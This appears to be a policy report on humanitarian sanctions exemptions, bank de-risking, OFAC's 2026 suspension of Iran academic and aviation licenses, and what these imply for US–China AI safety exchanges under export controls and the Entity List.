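Suppose a charity like the Belgian one in the Congo example, with the same government funding and a place in a UN response plan, sends $40,000 from its London account to a clinic abroad through a bank in Paris. An armed group on the UN's list taxes the clinic. The clinic buys its electricity from a company that both the EU and the UK have put on their own counterterrorism lists but the UN has not listed.

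| What the clinic pays | What the London bank can rely on | What the Paris bank can rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax to the armed group | The UK's 2023 exemption | The EU's 2023 exemption |
| Electricity bill | A UK license, if one covers this charity and this place | The EU's counterterrorism exemption, until February 22, 2027 |

Both banks can process the tax payment, although the London bank must also believe that it is necessary. The electricity bill is a problem because no general license covers this town. Even a license like the one for Gaza might not help, since the charity's money comes from Belgium. The charity has to apply to OFSI for its own license. Until it gets one, the London bank cannot send the money for the bill, and the Paris bank cannot use its exemption because the payment never reaches Paris.

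The charity could send only the tax, but the clinic would then have no power. The charity could also send the whole sum from an account in Brussels, which would work until February 22, 2027. If the EU exemption lapsed that day, the charity would need permission from an EU national authority as well.

An OFSI license might not be enough if the armed group behind the electricity company is also banned under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000. That act has no licensing provision, so the London bank could face much the same difficulty as an American charity under the material support law.

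If the charity leaves the UN response plan but keeps its EU partnership certificate, the Paris bank may still process the bill from the electricity company that the EU considers terrorist, because the EU's counterterrorism exemption accepts the certificate. The bank may no longer process the tax that the armed group charges, because the exemption for UN-listed groups does not accept the certificate. Neither rule is unreasonable by itself, since the EU was free to widen the list of exempt organizations for its own sanctions but not for the UN's.

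### What copying the text achieved

The shared wording saved work, because a charity that qualifies under the UN text can show the same evidence in London and Paris, and banks in both cities will recognize the categories. But a payment is protected only if every legal system on its route protects it. The electricity payment fails in London because the UK applied the text to fewer of its own sanctions, and it may fail in Paris next year because the EU gave its exemption an expiry date.

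The same would be true of an AI safety workshop in London with an American sponsor, Chinese guests and a French bank. If the governments involved agreed on one exemption for such exchanges, they would also have to agree on which of their laws it overrides and whether and when it expires. Those terms are harder to negotiate than the definition of a workshop, and a government that wanted to avoid committing itself could sign the common text and leave them out.

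## How banks, donors and aid groups responded

In the months after the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, some aid groups found that banks questioned their payments less often. The best-known improvement lasted less than a year, and most aid groups in two small surveys from 2024 and 2025 reported no clear change. The evidence is limited, partly because banks don't publish how many aid payments they delay or refuse.

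### The Norwegian Refugee Council's figures

The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), a large aid group, supplied the two most quoted numbers. Debarre reports that bank investigations of the NRC's payments fell 40 percent in the months after adoption, and that "de-risking practices" had then risen 300 percent as of November 2023. Banks de-risk when they drop or restrict a whole class of clients instead of judging each one.

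Both figures are percentages of an unstated number. A drop from 10 investigations to 6 could be chance, but a drop from 1,000 to 600 would be hard to attribute to chance. The two figures may also count different things. Debarre applies the 40 percent to investigations, which delay a payment, while CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, applies it to de-risking, which can lead to a charity losing its bank account.

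If NRC counted the same thing both times, every 100 cases before the resolution would have fallen to 60. A 300 percent rise would then bring the number to 240 if measured from that low point, or 400 if measured from the original level. Either way, NRC would have had far more cases at the end of 2023 than before the exemption existed.

We can't credit the early fall to Resolution 2664 alone, because the first US, British and EU exemptions followed within about ten weeks and banks were reacting to all of them at once. The rise followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 and the war in Gaza. Debarre attributes it to "the external environment" and the practices of some intermediary banks, while CSIS describes widespread false information about the conflict that left banks unsure whom they were paying.

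The rise is probably more informative than the fall, because banks became more cautious even though no government had withdrawn the main exemptions in the meantime.

NRC's counts can't show how other organizations fared, and NRC is unusually well placed because it has government funding and staff who specialize in sanctions. *Operationalising Protection* (Antouly, 2025), a later NRC publication comparing exemptions, mentions only "some reductions" in de-risking at first and gives no percentage.

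### Roundtables and interviews

The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action in UN Sanctions and Counterterrorism Regimes* (2023) summarizes a closed meeting of aid groups, governments, UN officials and independent experts on November 14, 2023. One organization told the meeting that banks had investigated 44 percent fewer of its payments in 2023 than in the same period of 2022. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous. If the organization was NRC, the 40 and 44 percent figures are a single observation.

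For the institute's 2024 paper, Debarre drew on further roundtables and on interviews, mostly with aid workers. Several described someone who had refused to help and then agreed:

- In Yemen, a bank released blocked payments after an aid group explained the exemptions to its compliance chief.
- In Libya and northwest Syria, money-transfer companies that had turned aid groups away began to accept them.
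- In the Sahel, a donor signed a funding agreement that the aid group thought would have been unthinkable before.
- In Afghanistan, aid groups moved some of their money out of hawala, an informal network of brokers, and back into banks.

The Yemen case is the most persuasive, because the payment, the bank and the client were the same before and after the conversation. But these examples were selected, and the people who offered them wanted the exemption to continue. Ireland, which had drafted the resolution with the United States, paid for the paper, which appeared a month before the Council voted on the 1267 regime. Debarre herself warned in an earlier article for the IPI Global Observatory (2023) that it is hard to attribute any improvement to the exemption alone.

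Two other studies from 2024 reached conclusions similar to those from the interviews. The Human Security Collective, a foundation in The Hague, mapped the side effects of financial sanctions on aid groups for the Dutch foreign ministry, and the Charity & Security Network studied how banks and donors had changed their policies. According to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*, the Dutch mapping found that banks in particular applied the exemption inconsistently. The Charity & Security Network's study found better access for aid but a continuing need for clearer guidelines. These findings don't measure how many payments went through that would once have failed.

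### Two small surveys

In October 2024 ICVA, a network of NGOs, surveyed organizations that work under sanctions or counterterrorism laws. *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations* (Spencer and Alderson, 2025) reports that about 80 percent of the 23 respondents had heard of Resolution 2664, but only 10 percent, or about two of them, had noticed any change in the difficulty of moving money. More than half were unsure whether the resolution had affected their work.

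The Charity & Security Network ran a later survey in November and December 2025 for a submission to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Twenty nonprofits answered. Three said the US licenses of 2022 and the guidance on them had improved their access to banks, seven reported no change since 2016, and ten were unsure.

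Four banks, two payment companies and five foundations or similar grantmakers answered a separate questionnaire. In the previous three years, five of the eleven had turned away new nonprofit clients or grantees, and four had closed or restricted existing relationships. Two had restored or expanded some relationships.

Neither survey used a random sample, so both may overcount groups with a grievance. Aid groups may also miss an improvement, because banks don't explain why they clear a payment and finance officers have little reason to remember a transfer that arrived on time. The many "unsure" answers therefore don't prove that nothing changed.

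The 2025 survey also came after the Trump administration had labeled Latin American drug cartels as terrorist organizations and accused parts of the American nonprofit sector of supporting terrorism, according to the Charity & Security Network. Even if the exemption had reassured banks in 2023, these actions could have made them wary again by 2025.

An aid group's size probably explains some of the difference between NRC's early experience and the survey results. A large organization can send a lawyer to talk to the bank. Spencer and Alderson report that a Syrian women's peacebuilding group with offices in several countries had managed to open only one bank account. In a survey of members of the Muslim Charities Forum, a British network, 68 percent had struggled to open an account and 42 percent had at some point lost banking services completely. Bank software often flags payments that include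 both the name of a high-risk place and a word such as "Islamic," and a new exemption doesn't change those settings.

### Why a bank refuses a lawful payment

Banks refuse aid payments mostly for financial reasons. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main cause of de-risking. Only two of the eleven banks and funders in the 2025 survey named profitability as a challenge, but seven named compliance costs, which are a large part of what makes charities unprofitable for banks to serve.

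A hypothetical charity brings its bank $2,000 a year in fees. The bank spends $1,200 of staff time checking the charity's partners and payments. It also estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it will miss something and face a $10 million penalty, an average of $1,000 a year. A simple exemption might cut that chance to 1 in 50,000.

| Hypothetical case | Yearly fees | Cost of checks | Average cost of penalties | Bank's result |
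| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exemption | $2,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 | Loses $200 |
| Simple exemption | $2,000 | $1,200 | $200 | Gains $600 |
| Exemption with conditions to verify | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 | Loses $200 |

In the last row, the bank has to confirm that the charity belongs to a UN response plan and that its project counts as a basic need. These extra checks cancel the bank's gain from the lower risk. According to Antouly, banks similarly told NRC that every added criterion means more compliance work, longer delays and a greater chance that the bank drops the client.

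Few banks would calculate the risk explicitly like this. The employee who decides may only consider that approving a bad payment could end their career and refusing a payment won't. Besides fines, banks can face closer scrutiny by examiners, criminal investigations and even the temporary loss of a banking license, according to CSIS.

A charity needs more than a willing bank, because its bank seldom has a direct link to a bank in, say, Yemen. The bank sends the money through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks and pass payments along. Each correspondent applies its own rules, and the charity usually has nobody to call there because it is not a client. If three banks in a row each clear 90 percent of such payments, and decide independently, about 73 percent arrive (0.9³). One nonprofit in the 2025 survey had moved to a regional bank and still could not wire dollars abroad,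 because its payments stopped in New York and came back.

Banks also worry about laws other than sanctions. Debarre points out that laws against money laundering and terrorist financing have no humanitarian exemption, so a bank must investigate a suspicious transfer even when the asset freeze no longer applies to it. One respondent to the 2025 survey complained that examiners questioned the source of a charity's money even when most of it came from the US government.

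An AI safety workshop would be an even less attractive client for a bank. It might need one payment to a Chinese university and then bring the bank no more business for a year. One nonprofit in the 2025 survey said its work on Palestine and China-related issues had been flagged, although most people and organizations in China are not under an asset freeze.

### Contracts stricter than the law

Donors can undo an exemption through the terms of their grants. If a grant agreement forbids any payment to a listed group, the donor can demand its money back when an aid agency pays that group a checkpoint toll, even though the exemption allows the payment. The agency will probably avoid the road. It may also copy the clause into its agreement with a local partner, which has even less power to object.

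Some aid groups told the International Peace Institute's meeting that donors had asked for more compliance reports since the resolution, fearing that the exemption would make aid diversion more likely. Debarre found that by late 2024 some development donors had stopped requiring aid groups to check the final recipients of aid against sanctions lists, which many aid groups refuse to do on principle, while other donors had changed nothing. Donors had also become more willing to fund projects in areas controlled by listed groups, including parts of Sudan and the eastern Congo.

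A donor government has political reasons to keep a strict clause. If a newspaper reports that taxpayers' money reached a terrorist group, the legality of the payment is a weak defence for the minister.

### Why an expiry date makes it worse

To use an exemption routinely, a bank has to rewrite its policies, retrain staff and adjust its screening software. Suppose this costs the hypothetical bank $30,000, and it has twenty charities like the one in the table. With a simple exemption, it gains $600 a year from each, or $12,000 a year, and recovers its costs after two and a half years. If the exemption lasts only two years, the bank would lose $6,000 by adapting, so it continues to refuse.

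Antouly reports that some officials and companies said they had been discouraged from changing their policies because they expected the exemption to expire soon. The confusion came partly from the end date on the EU's counterterrorism exemption.

An exemption's expiry date can also disrupt aid work well before the exemption ends. One aid group told Debarre that its contract with a supplier for a future water project in Syria depended on the exemption staying in force. An exemption with six months left may be no use to a project that takes two years.

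The Somalia exemption of 2010 has had the most time to take effect. At a roundtable in June 2024, one humanitarian organization said that the exemption had only recently changed behavior as its drafters intended. Debarre cites this as evidence of how long it takes to reverse old habits. The yearly renewals up to 2020 and the lack of a matching US exemption probably slowed the change.

By 2024, however, Resolution 2664 and the US licenses also covered Somalia, so banks may have been responding to those rather than to the original exemption, which was fourteen years old. Either way, an exemption that governments adopt during a crisis will probably come too late to influence banks before the crisis ends.

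The Council removed the last time limit from the UN exemption in December 2024. That should have encouraged banks, but the US political climate changed a few weeks later, so we can't tell from the 2025 survey whether it did.

### What might persuade the banks

Guidance is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is disappointing. In 2021 US regulators rewrote the manual for bank examiners to state that banks are "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving charities. Four years later, seven of the eleven banks and funders in the Charity & Security Network's survey still called supervisors' expectations for nonprofit accounts excessive. Eight said that US agencies rarely gave them clear guidance on nonprofit clients. The blocked payment in Yemen suggests that an explanation can work when someone gives it directly to the person who decides, but few small charities can arrange such a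 meeting.

Comfort letters and safe harbors directly reduce a bank's risk of being penalized. In a comfort letter, a government assures a bank that it won't pursue the bank for a particular kind of payment. A safe harbor is a rule that removes or reduces penalties, such as those for an honest mistake, if a bank stays within set conditions. Debarre recommends that states consider both, but cites no case in which either changed a bank's behavior.

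Their effect would be limited even if they worked perfectly, because removing all risk of a penalty only lets the bank break even, as the table's last row shows. Debarre therefore also suggests paying banks that carry humanitarian payments, or giving them public recognition. In 2022, CSIS presented a US working group's similar call for incentives for banks to take nonprofit clients.

Belgium has gone further, with a law on the right to a bank account. Spencer and Alderson list it as a practice other countries could copy. Such a law can stop a bank from simply turning a charity away, but it does not bind a correspondent bank in New York.

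The most popular remedy is a standing working group of banks, government departments and aid groups. By late 2024 such groups were active in Britain, the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Switzerland and Germany were setting up their own, and Nigeria started one that year. Members generally speak well of them. In the 2025 survey, six of the eleven banks and funders and eight of the twenty nonprofits thought information sharing had partly improved since 2016. Nobody seems to have measured whether more payments go through in countries that have a group.

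Working groups also need funding. The last two rounds of the American group, from 2021 to 2022 and from 2023 to 2024, relied on money from USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. The Charity & Security Network reports that US officials drastically reduced their contact with nonprofits that year. Banks therefore lost a source of reassurance, even though the licenses stayed in force.

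### Permission without money

An exemption lets an aid group make payments such as a clinic's electricity bill, but it only helps if the group has money to spend. CSIS reported in late 2024 that donors had covered 44 percent of the UN's humanitarian plan for Afghanistan, 47 percent of the plan for Yemen and 26 percent of the regional plan for Sudan. The United States then cut aid in 2025, and Britain and other donors announced cuts of their own.

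The cuts can also weaken the legal protection. Resolution 2664 covers only publicly funded NGOs, so an NGO that loses its last public grant may lose the exemption too.

Banks also have less reason to help, since smaller transfers may bring in lower fees while the checks cost about the same. Aid groups have less to spend on answering the banks' questions. One nonprofit in the 2025 survey said it spends $100,000 a year complying with financial rules.

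Falling budgets will also make the evidence harder to interpret. An organization that sends half as many payments will probably have fewer of them investigated, even if its banks are as cautious as before. Any drop in blocked payments in 2025 or 2026 would need to be compared with the number of payments sent, which NRC's percentages also lacked.

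## What happened to licenses for academic exchange and technical safety

On August 24, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the US Treasury began a campaign it called Operation Economic Outcast. This is the closest test so far of how a crisis affects exchanges between researchers. The two governments had failed to agree on fully reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and according to To Vima, Washington had shifted its focus from military operations to Iran's economy. On the campaign's first day, OFAC put sanctions on nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and suspended five general licenses indefinitely.

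| Suspended license | What it had allowed |
| --- | --- |
| General License G | Student exchanges, scholarships, online courses, admissions tests and some research at Iranian universities |
| Conferences | Iranians taking part in public conferences, exhibitions and performances in the United States or third countries |
| Programs in third countries | US colleges hiring or enrolling Iranians in undergraduate programs held outside both countries |
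| Personal remittances | Non-commercial payments to and from people in Iran, such as money for relatives |
| General License F | Professional and amateur sports exchanges |

Few AI safety workshops would have qualified even before August. The conference license covered public events and excluded the Iranian government, according to the law firm Davis Polk in *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026). The license for third-country programs excluded mathematics, science and engineering unless a degree in the humanities, social sciences, law or business required them.

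### An afternoon's work

OFAC gave its reasons for suspending the licenses in the rule itself, *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026). It cited Iran's disruption of energy markets, attacks on US partners, rebuilding of weapons programs, efforts to make money from the strait, and support for terrorist groups. None of these reasons concerned students or conferences, and OFAC did not accuse anyone of misusing the licenses. The U.S. Treasury's press release, *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, described the suspended licenses as giving Iranians access to "the U.S. cultural and academic system." On that view, academic exchange is a favor to Iran that the United States can withdraw.

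The rule reached the Federal Register's office on August 24 and took effect that day, two days before its scheduled publication. OFAC skipped public comment on foreign affairs grounds, as it had when it issued the humanitarian licenses in 2022.

A second license, General License BB, let people wind down existing activities until just after midnight on September 8. OFAC required any payment to a blocked person to go into a blocked account in the United States. A US college that owed a fee to a blocked Iranian university could therefore pay the debt, but the university could not use the money.

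OFAC first told people who wanted to continue after September 8 how to apply for a specific license. Seventeen days later, it adopted a presumption that it would deny specific licenses for Iran "except as required by law" or in circumstances such as a risk to life, limb or environmental safety (*Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast*, 2026).

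OFAC "stayed" the five licenses instead of repealing them, so it could restore them by issuing another brief notice. It does not appear to have done so by early December. On November 23 it was still adding names to the sanctions list, according to OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026).

### What students and universities lost

The effect on students was immediate. Educational Testing Service, the American organization that runs the TOEFL English exam, suspended it in Iran, and Iranian media reported that the PTE and Duolingo tests were suspended too. Hürriyet Daily News' *US sanctions threaten to crush Iranian students' dreams* describes a 32-year-old pastry shop worker from Lahijan who had planned to take the TOEFL in September to study psychology in Italy. Because the exam is American, the United States had disrupted her application to an Italian university, and she was trying to get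 a loan to take the exam in a neighboring country, perhaps Armenia.

Universities had to review much more than the activities that OFAC had suspended. In *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026), the University of California told its staff that export control officers had to review every new or ongoing activity involving Iran, Iranian institutions or people located in Iran. This included research collaborations, transfers of data and software, and remote teaching for an Iranian university. Any activity that needed a specific license had to stop until the license arrived, which the university expected to take three to twelve months or longer.

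Even lawful work therefore had to wait for a university official. Nobody appears to have counted how many conferences or joint projects ended.

### A license with no expiry date

General License G was in force for more than twelve years without a renewal. It survived the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the "maximum pressure" sanctions that followed. A university that met its terms could rely on it without applying. Resolution 2664 also requires no renewal or application, but neither feature makes an exemption harder to revoke. Revoking the resolution would take a Security Council vote that no permanent member vetoes, while OFAC could end General License G alone.

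Nothing in General License G's long record indicated how it would end. The 2022 humanitarian licenses have lasted four years so far, and General License G's history is a reason for caution about expecting them to continue.

A fixed term did not prevent early revocation either. In June 2026 the two governments agreed on a memorandum that might have led to sanctions relief, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* (2026). OFAC then issued General License X, which allowed sales of Iranian oil. Iran Watch's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026) gives its end date as August 21. OFAC revoked it on July 7, sixteen days after the date on the license, according to Iran Watch's *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026). Oil traders knew the latest date the license would end, but OFAC had not promised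 to keep it until then.

### Conferences in Cuba

Five weeks after the Iran suspensions, OFAC withdrew a similar authorization for Cuba. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that from September 30, people under US jurisdiction could no longer attend or organize professional meetings there. OFAC posted this explanation on September 29.

OFAC also narrowed the rules for educational travel. A graduate student at an American university can still do noncommercial research in Cuba for a degree, but the research must be about Cuba, so a thesis on machine learning probably could not qualify.

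The Cuba rules were more generous to people with existing plans than the Iran rules were. Anyone already in Cuba for a professional meeting had until October 30 to leave, and students who had booked at least a flight or a room under the old educational rules could still make the trip. OFAC withdrew permission for conferences with Iranians outside Iran and for professional meetings in Cuba within a six-week period, which suggests that the war was not the only reason for the Iran decision.

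### Which permissions survived

OFAC left several Iran authorizations in place. Davis Polk mentions some for humanitarian, journalistic and publishing work. Neither of OFAC's suspension notices lists the food and medicine licenses or General License E, which covers NGOs.

| Authorization for Iran | Legal basis | Status by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic exchange, conferences, sports, remittances | OFAC's discretion | Suspended |
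| NGO services (General License E) | OFAC's discretion | Apparently in force |
| Food, medicine and medical devices | OFAC rules under the Trade Sanctions Reform Act | Apparently in force |
| Published information, such as books and films | Exemption in the emergency powers act | In force |

"In force" may mean only that OFAC has not suspended an authorization yet. Davis Polk expected more suspensions if the conflict continued, and OFAC suspended several aviation provisions two weeks later. With that caveat, five reasons could plausibly explain why OFAC ended some licenses and kept others.

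OFAC cannot suspend an exemption that Congress wrote into law. The main example is the Trade Sanctions Reform Act, which protects exports of food and medicine. OFAC recognized such limits on its power in its September policy, which included the words "except as required by law."

The act still requires one-year licenses for Iran. In 2001, OFAC planned a fast procedure for issuing them, but it soon found that it could not process applications as quickly as it had hoped. According to OFAC's *Report of Licensing Activities* (2026), it received 322 applications from January to March 2026, issued three licenses and formally denied none. Almost all of its 298 decisions must therefore have closed the file or interpreted the rules without granting a license.

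General licenses already cover most food and medicine exports to Iran, according to the eCFR, and these figures don't count exporters who use them. The figures therefore don't show that food and medicine stopped reaching Iran. They also predate the suspensions. Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026) notes that OFAC published its report for the following quarter that day, so OFAC was at least still meeting the act's reporting requirement.

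OFAC's *General License E* authorizes services for not-for-profit work that directly benefits the Iranian people, such as disaster relief and running orphanages. It rests on the same discretionary power as the suspended licenses, so its statutory basis can't explain why it survived.

General License F, for sports, is an unusually good comparison for General License E, for NGOs. OFAC issued both on September 10, 2013, according to its *Publication of Iran General Licenses E and F* (2014). They were created under the same regulations, and both were still in force thirteen years later. Then OFAC suspended the sports license and left the one for NGOs in place. The licenses' age and legal form can't explain the difference, so the reason must lie in what they allowed or who cared about them.

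Resolution 2664 may have discouraged OFAC from changing or revoking General License E, but nothing in the published record shows that it did. The United States holds that the UN asset freezes on Iran returned in 2025, and the resolution probably requires it to permit aid under them. Most of what the license allows, though, does not involve anyone under a UN freeze. The license exempts these activities from the much wider US embargo, which forbids nearly all services to Iran. The resolution also does not cover journalism or publishing, and OFAC did not refer to it in August.

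Having an organized constituency did not save the academic or remittance licenses. Universities have lobbyists, and several hundred thousand Americans have family ties to Iran. The remittance license had been in force since October 2012 and mattered directly to American voters.

Neither group had a chance to object, because OFAC announced the suspension on the day it took effect. A lobby is probably more useful years earlier, when it can get protection written into law, as American farmers did in 2000. Publishers got similar protection by suing OFAC in 2004 over its restrictions on editing manuscripts from countries such as Iran. They relied on the statutory exemption for published information, and OFAC issued a general license for publishing that December.

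One possible explanation is the political backlash that blocking medicine would cause. If OFAC stopped disaster relief or the running of orphanages, people could die and newspapers could name them, whereas canceling a soccer match or seminar has no comparable victims. This explanation fits the NGO and sports licenses well, and it also fits the exception for risks to life in OFAC's September policy.

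Remittances bring foreign currency into Iran, so a government trying to cut off Iran's income has a reason to stop them. The argument that an exchange benefits the adversary is much weaker for sports. Export Law Blog's *Well, This Will Bring Iran to Its Knees*, written by a sanctions lawyer, predicts that keeping Iranian athletes out of the United States will have little effect. Shortly before OFAC issued the sports license, the lawyer had helped an Iranian umpire get a license to work at the US Open.

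Blocking relief work risks political backlash, and the work is of limited use to Iran's military, so it is hard to separate the effect of backlash from that of benefit to the adversary. The sports license slightly supports the backlash explanation. A tennis match probably benefits the Iranian government less than a relief project that saves it money on helping its own citizens, yet OFAC suspended the license for the tennis match. However, the government may gain prestige from sport, and a single pair of licenses is weak evidence.

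The evidence shows that not every license without a statute behind it ends in a crisis. But it offers little comfort to AI safety researchers, because their exchanges have no statute of their own and few voters who support them, and the people they might protect from an accident don't yet know who they are.

### Aircraft safety in Iran

One authorization that OFAC suspended on September 8 was meant to protect people from accidents. Cozen O'Connor's *Treasury Continues Tightening Iranian Sanctions With Target at Aviation Industry* reports that OFAC had been willing to consider licenses for goods, services and technology that kept civil aviation safe, including US-built passenger planes. OFAC reviewed requests case by case, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash Operation Economic Outcast Update Aviation Sector Sanctions* (2026), so an airline always had to apply.

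OFAC suspended three general licenses along with it. One allowed payments for flying over Iran and for emergency landings there by American aircraft. Another covered fuel and emergency repairs for non-Iranian airlines serving Iran. The third, General License J-1, let foreign airlines fly certain aircraft to Iran on temporary visits. Holland & Knight (2026) say airlines can no longer do this without significant sanctions risks. Users of the three licenses had until September 23 to wind down.

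The Treasury explained the government's distrust of the industry in its August 24 press release, which accused Iran's commercial airlines, many of them controlled by the Iranian government or the Revolutionary Guard, of carrying fighters, weapons and cash. A new engine part can make a plane safer whether it carries passengers or fighters. AI safety work can raise the same problem, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army.

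An Iranian airline might still get a license, because OFAC's policy of September 10 makes an exception for risks to life and limb, and the airline could argue that a worn-out part poses such a risk. But it can no longer rely on a published policy for aircraft safety, and will have to persuade an agency that expects to refuse the application.

### Nuclear waivers in Iran

The United States had earlier faced the same choice over nuclear projects in Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, foreign specialists were helping to make Iranian sites less useful for weapons. They were helping to redesign the Arak reactor to produce less plutonium, and to convert part of the underground enrichment plant at Fordow to make isotopes for medicine and industry. Russia also supplied fuel and services to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

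When the United States left the deal in 2018, its renewed sanctions threatened the companies doing this work. The State Department issued waivers to protect them. A 2012 law allowed waivers for up to 180 days at a time, and in May 2019 the department cut renewals to 90 days. The Secretary of State could end a waiver by revoking it or by not renewing it.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo ended the Fordow waiver in December 2019, after Iran had resumed uranium enrichment there. In May 2020 he announced the end of the waivers for Arak and for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, with sixty days to wind down. He extended the waiver for the operating reactor at Bushehr, citing the safety of its operations. The Biden administration restored the other waivers in February 2022, while trying to revive the deal.

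The Arak and Fordow projects served an American interest by making it harder for Iran to build a bomb, but the administration ended their waivers once it decided that pressure on Iran mattered more. It kept the waiver for Bushehr, where the reactor was running and an accident could have contaminated the Gulf states across the water, several of them American partners. The administration was apparently more persuaded by an immediate hazard than by one that might develop over several years.

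### Reactors and spacecraft under the Russia sanctions

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned exports of technology with military uses to Russia but let national authorities permit them for certain purposes. These included the operation, maintenance and safety of civil nuclear plants, civil nuclear research and intergovernmental space programs. Exporters had to apply for approval case by case, so these purposes were not exempt from the ban.

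Deleting these provisions would have required the agreement of all 27 EU governments, although a national authority could refuse any single application. The provisions appear to have survived at least through 2025. Several governments had a strong interest in keeping the nuclear provision because their countries ran Soviet-designed reactors that depended on Russian fuel or parts, and Hungary repeatedly threatened to veto sanctions on Russia's nuclear industry.

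EU export rules still left room for cooperation with Russia in space, but permission alone was not enough to keep a joint Mars mission going. The European Space Agency, which is separate from the EU, had planned to launch a Mars rover on a Russian rocket in 2022. Its member governments no longer wanted the joint project and suspended it that March, and the agency ended the partnership in July.

US export controls made similar allowances. In February 2022 the Commerce Department adopted a policy of denying most applications to export sensitive technology to Russia, but it still reviewed applications for flight safety and government space cooperation case by case. The department could have ended the case-by-case policy on its own, as OFAC later did with its policy on aircraft safety in Iran.

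Cooperation on the International Space Station continued anyway. In July 2022 NASA and the Russian space agency Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew, and mixed crews were still flying in 2025. The station was designed so that neither side could easily run it alone. Russian engines help keep it in orbit, and American solar panels supply most of its power.

| Case | Legal form | Who could end it | What happened |
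| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft safety in Iran | Policy of considering applications | OFAC | Suspended in September 2026 |
| Nuclear projects in Iran | Waivers of up to 180 days | The Secretary of State | Fordow and Arak waivers ended, Bushehr's extended |
| Nuclear safety in Russia | Permits under EU law | All 27 governments, or one authority for a single permit | Provision survived at least through 2025 |
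| Space cooperation with Russia, EU | Permits under EU law | All 27 governments, or one authority for a single permit | Provision survived, but the joint Mars mission ended |
| Space cooperation with Russia, US | Policy of considering applications | The Commerce Department | Work on the space station continued |

The legal form of these protections does not reliably predict their outcomes. The space station relied on the same weak kind of policy as aircraft safety in Iran, but its crews kept flying because the United States and Russia would both have lost the station if either had stopped cooperating. AI safety exchanges don't yet create this kind of dependence. If the United States and China stopped sharing test results, each country's AI systems would keep running as before.

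## Which laws can stop an AI safety exchange

As of December 2026, an American scientist can legally discuss almost any AI safety research with a Chinese colleague if they plan to publish it. The law becomes an obstacle when they want to keep the work secret, when one of them works for an organization on a government list, or when they need to share computers. Most of the relevant US rules are export controls. The Chinese rules also cover data, secrets and travel.

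### US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* counts revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, whether in conversation or on a screen, as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a visitor from Beijing at a workshop in California has exported it to China, and could go to prison for up to twenty years if the violation was willful.

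Most workshop talks carry no such risk, because BIS exempts published information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* covers anything on a public website or presented without restrictions at a conference "generally accessible to the interested public." A researcher can also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or to the organizers of an open conference, provided the researcher intends it to become public if accepted.

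BIS also exempts the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that the work can qualify even if no journal accepts it. Two professors can therefore discuss unfinished results even at an invitation-only meeting.

Neither exemption has an expiry date, and nobody has to apply for either one. The policy on fundamental research goes back to a 1985 directive from President Reagan. BIS could narrow both exemptions without asking for public comment, but a rule that required a license to publish would probably conflict with the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government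 relaxed its rules.

The exemption for fundamental research covers a project's results but not its inputs. If an AI company shares unpublished code for an experiment, the code stays under BIS's rules even if everyone plans to publish the findings. Companies also tend to review what their staff publish, and once a company decides to keep a result secret, the exemption no longer covers it. This matters a lot for AI safety because many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for companies.

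Even information under BIS's rules often needs no license, depending on what it is, where it is going and who receives it. An American company could probably give an unpublished method for testing chatbots to an ordinary Chinese university without applying for a license. Sharing tests for dangerous abilities is riskier, since a detailed set of questions about making nerve agents may itself contain controlled chemical know-how.

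Another exemption would suit some safety work. When BIS restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, American companies became wary of technical standards meetings that Huawei's engineers attended. BIS issued a special permission for those meetings in 2020 and has since widened it into an exemption for work on standards that the participants intend to publish. The exemption mostly covers technology that BIS controls lightly or not at all. American and Chinese engineers could probably use it to write a common test of whether a model accepts a shutdown command, for example.

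### The Entity List

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that can receive American goods, software and technology only with a license. The requirement usually covers even ordinary items that BIS does not otherwise control, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse a license. The list does not freeze assets, and an American can still pay a listed institute's conference fee, listen to its scientists and send them published papers.

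Two Chinese organizations that have taken part in AI safety work are on the Entity List. BIS added Zhipu, which develops language models, in January 2025, eight months after the company signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety a year earlier. BIS cited military work in both cases and does not appear to have removed either organization since. The list also includes Huawei, the facial-recognition company SenseTime, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and several universities with military ties.

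A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organization to the list by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. This makes it easier to add an organization than to remove one, whereas the Security Council's voting rule protects the humanitarian exemption.

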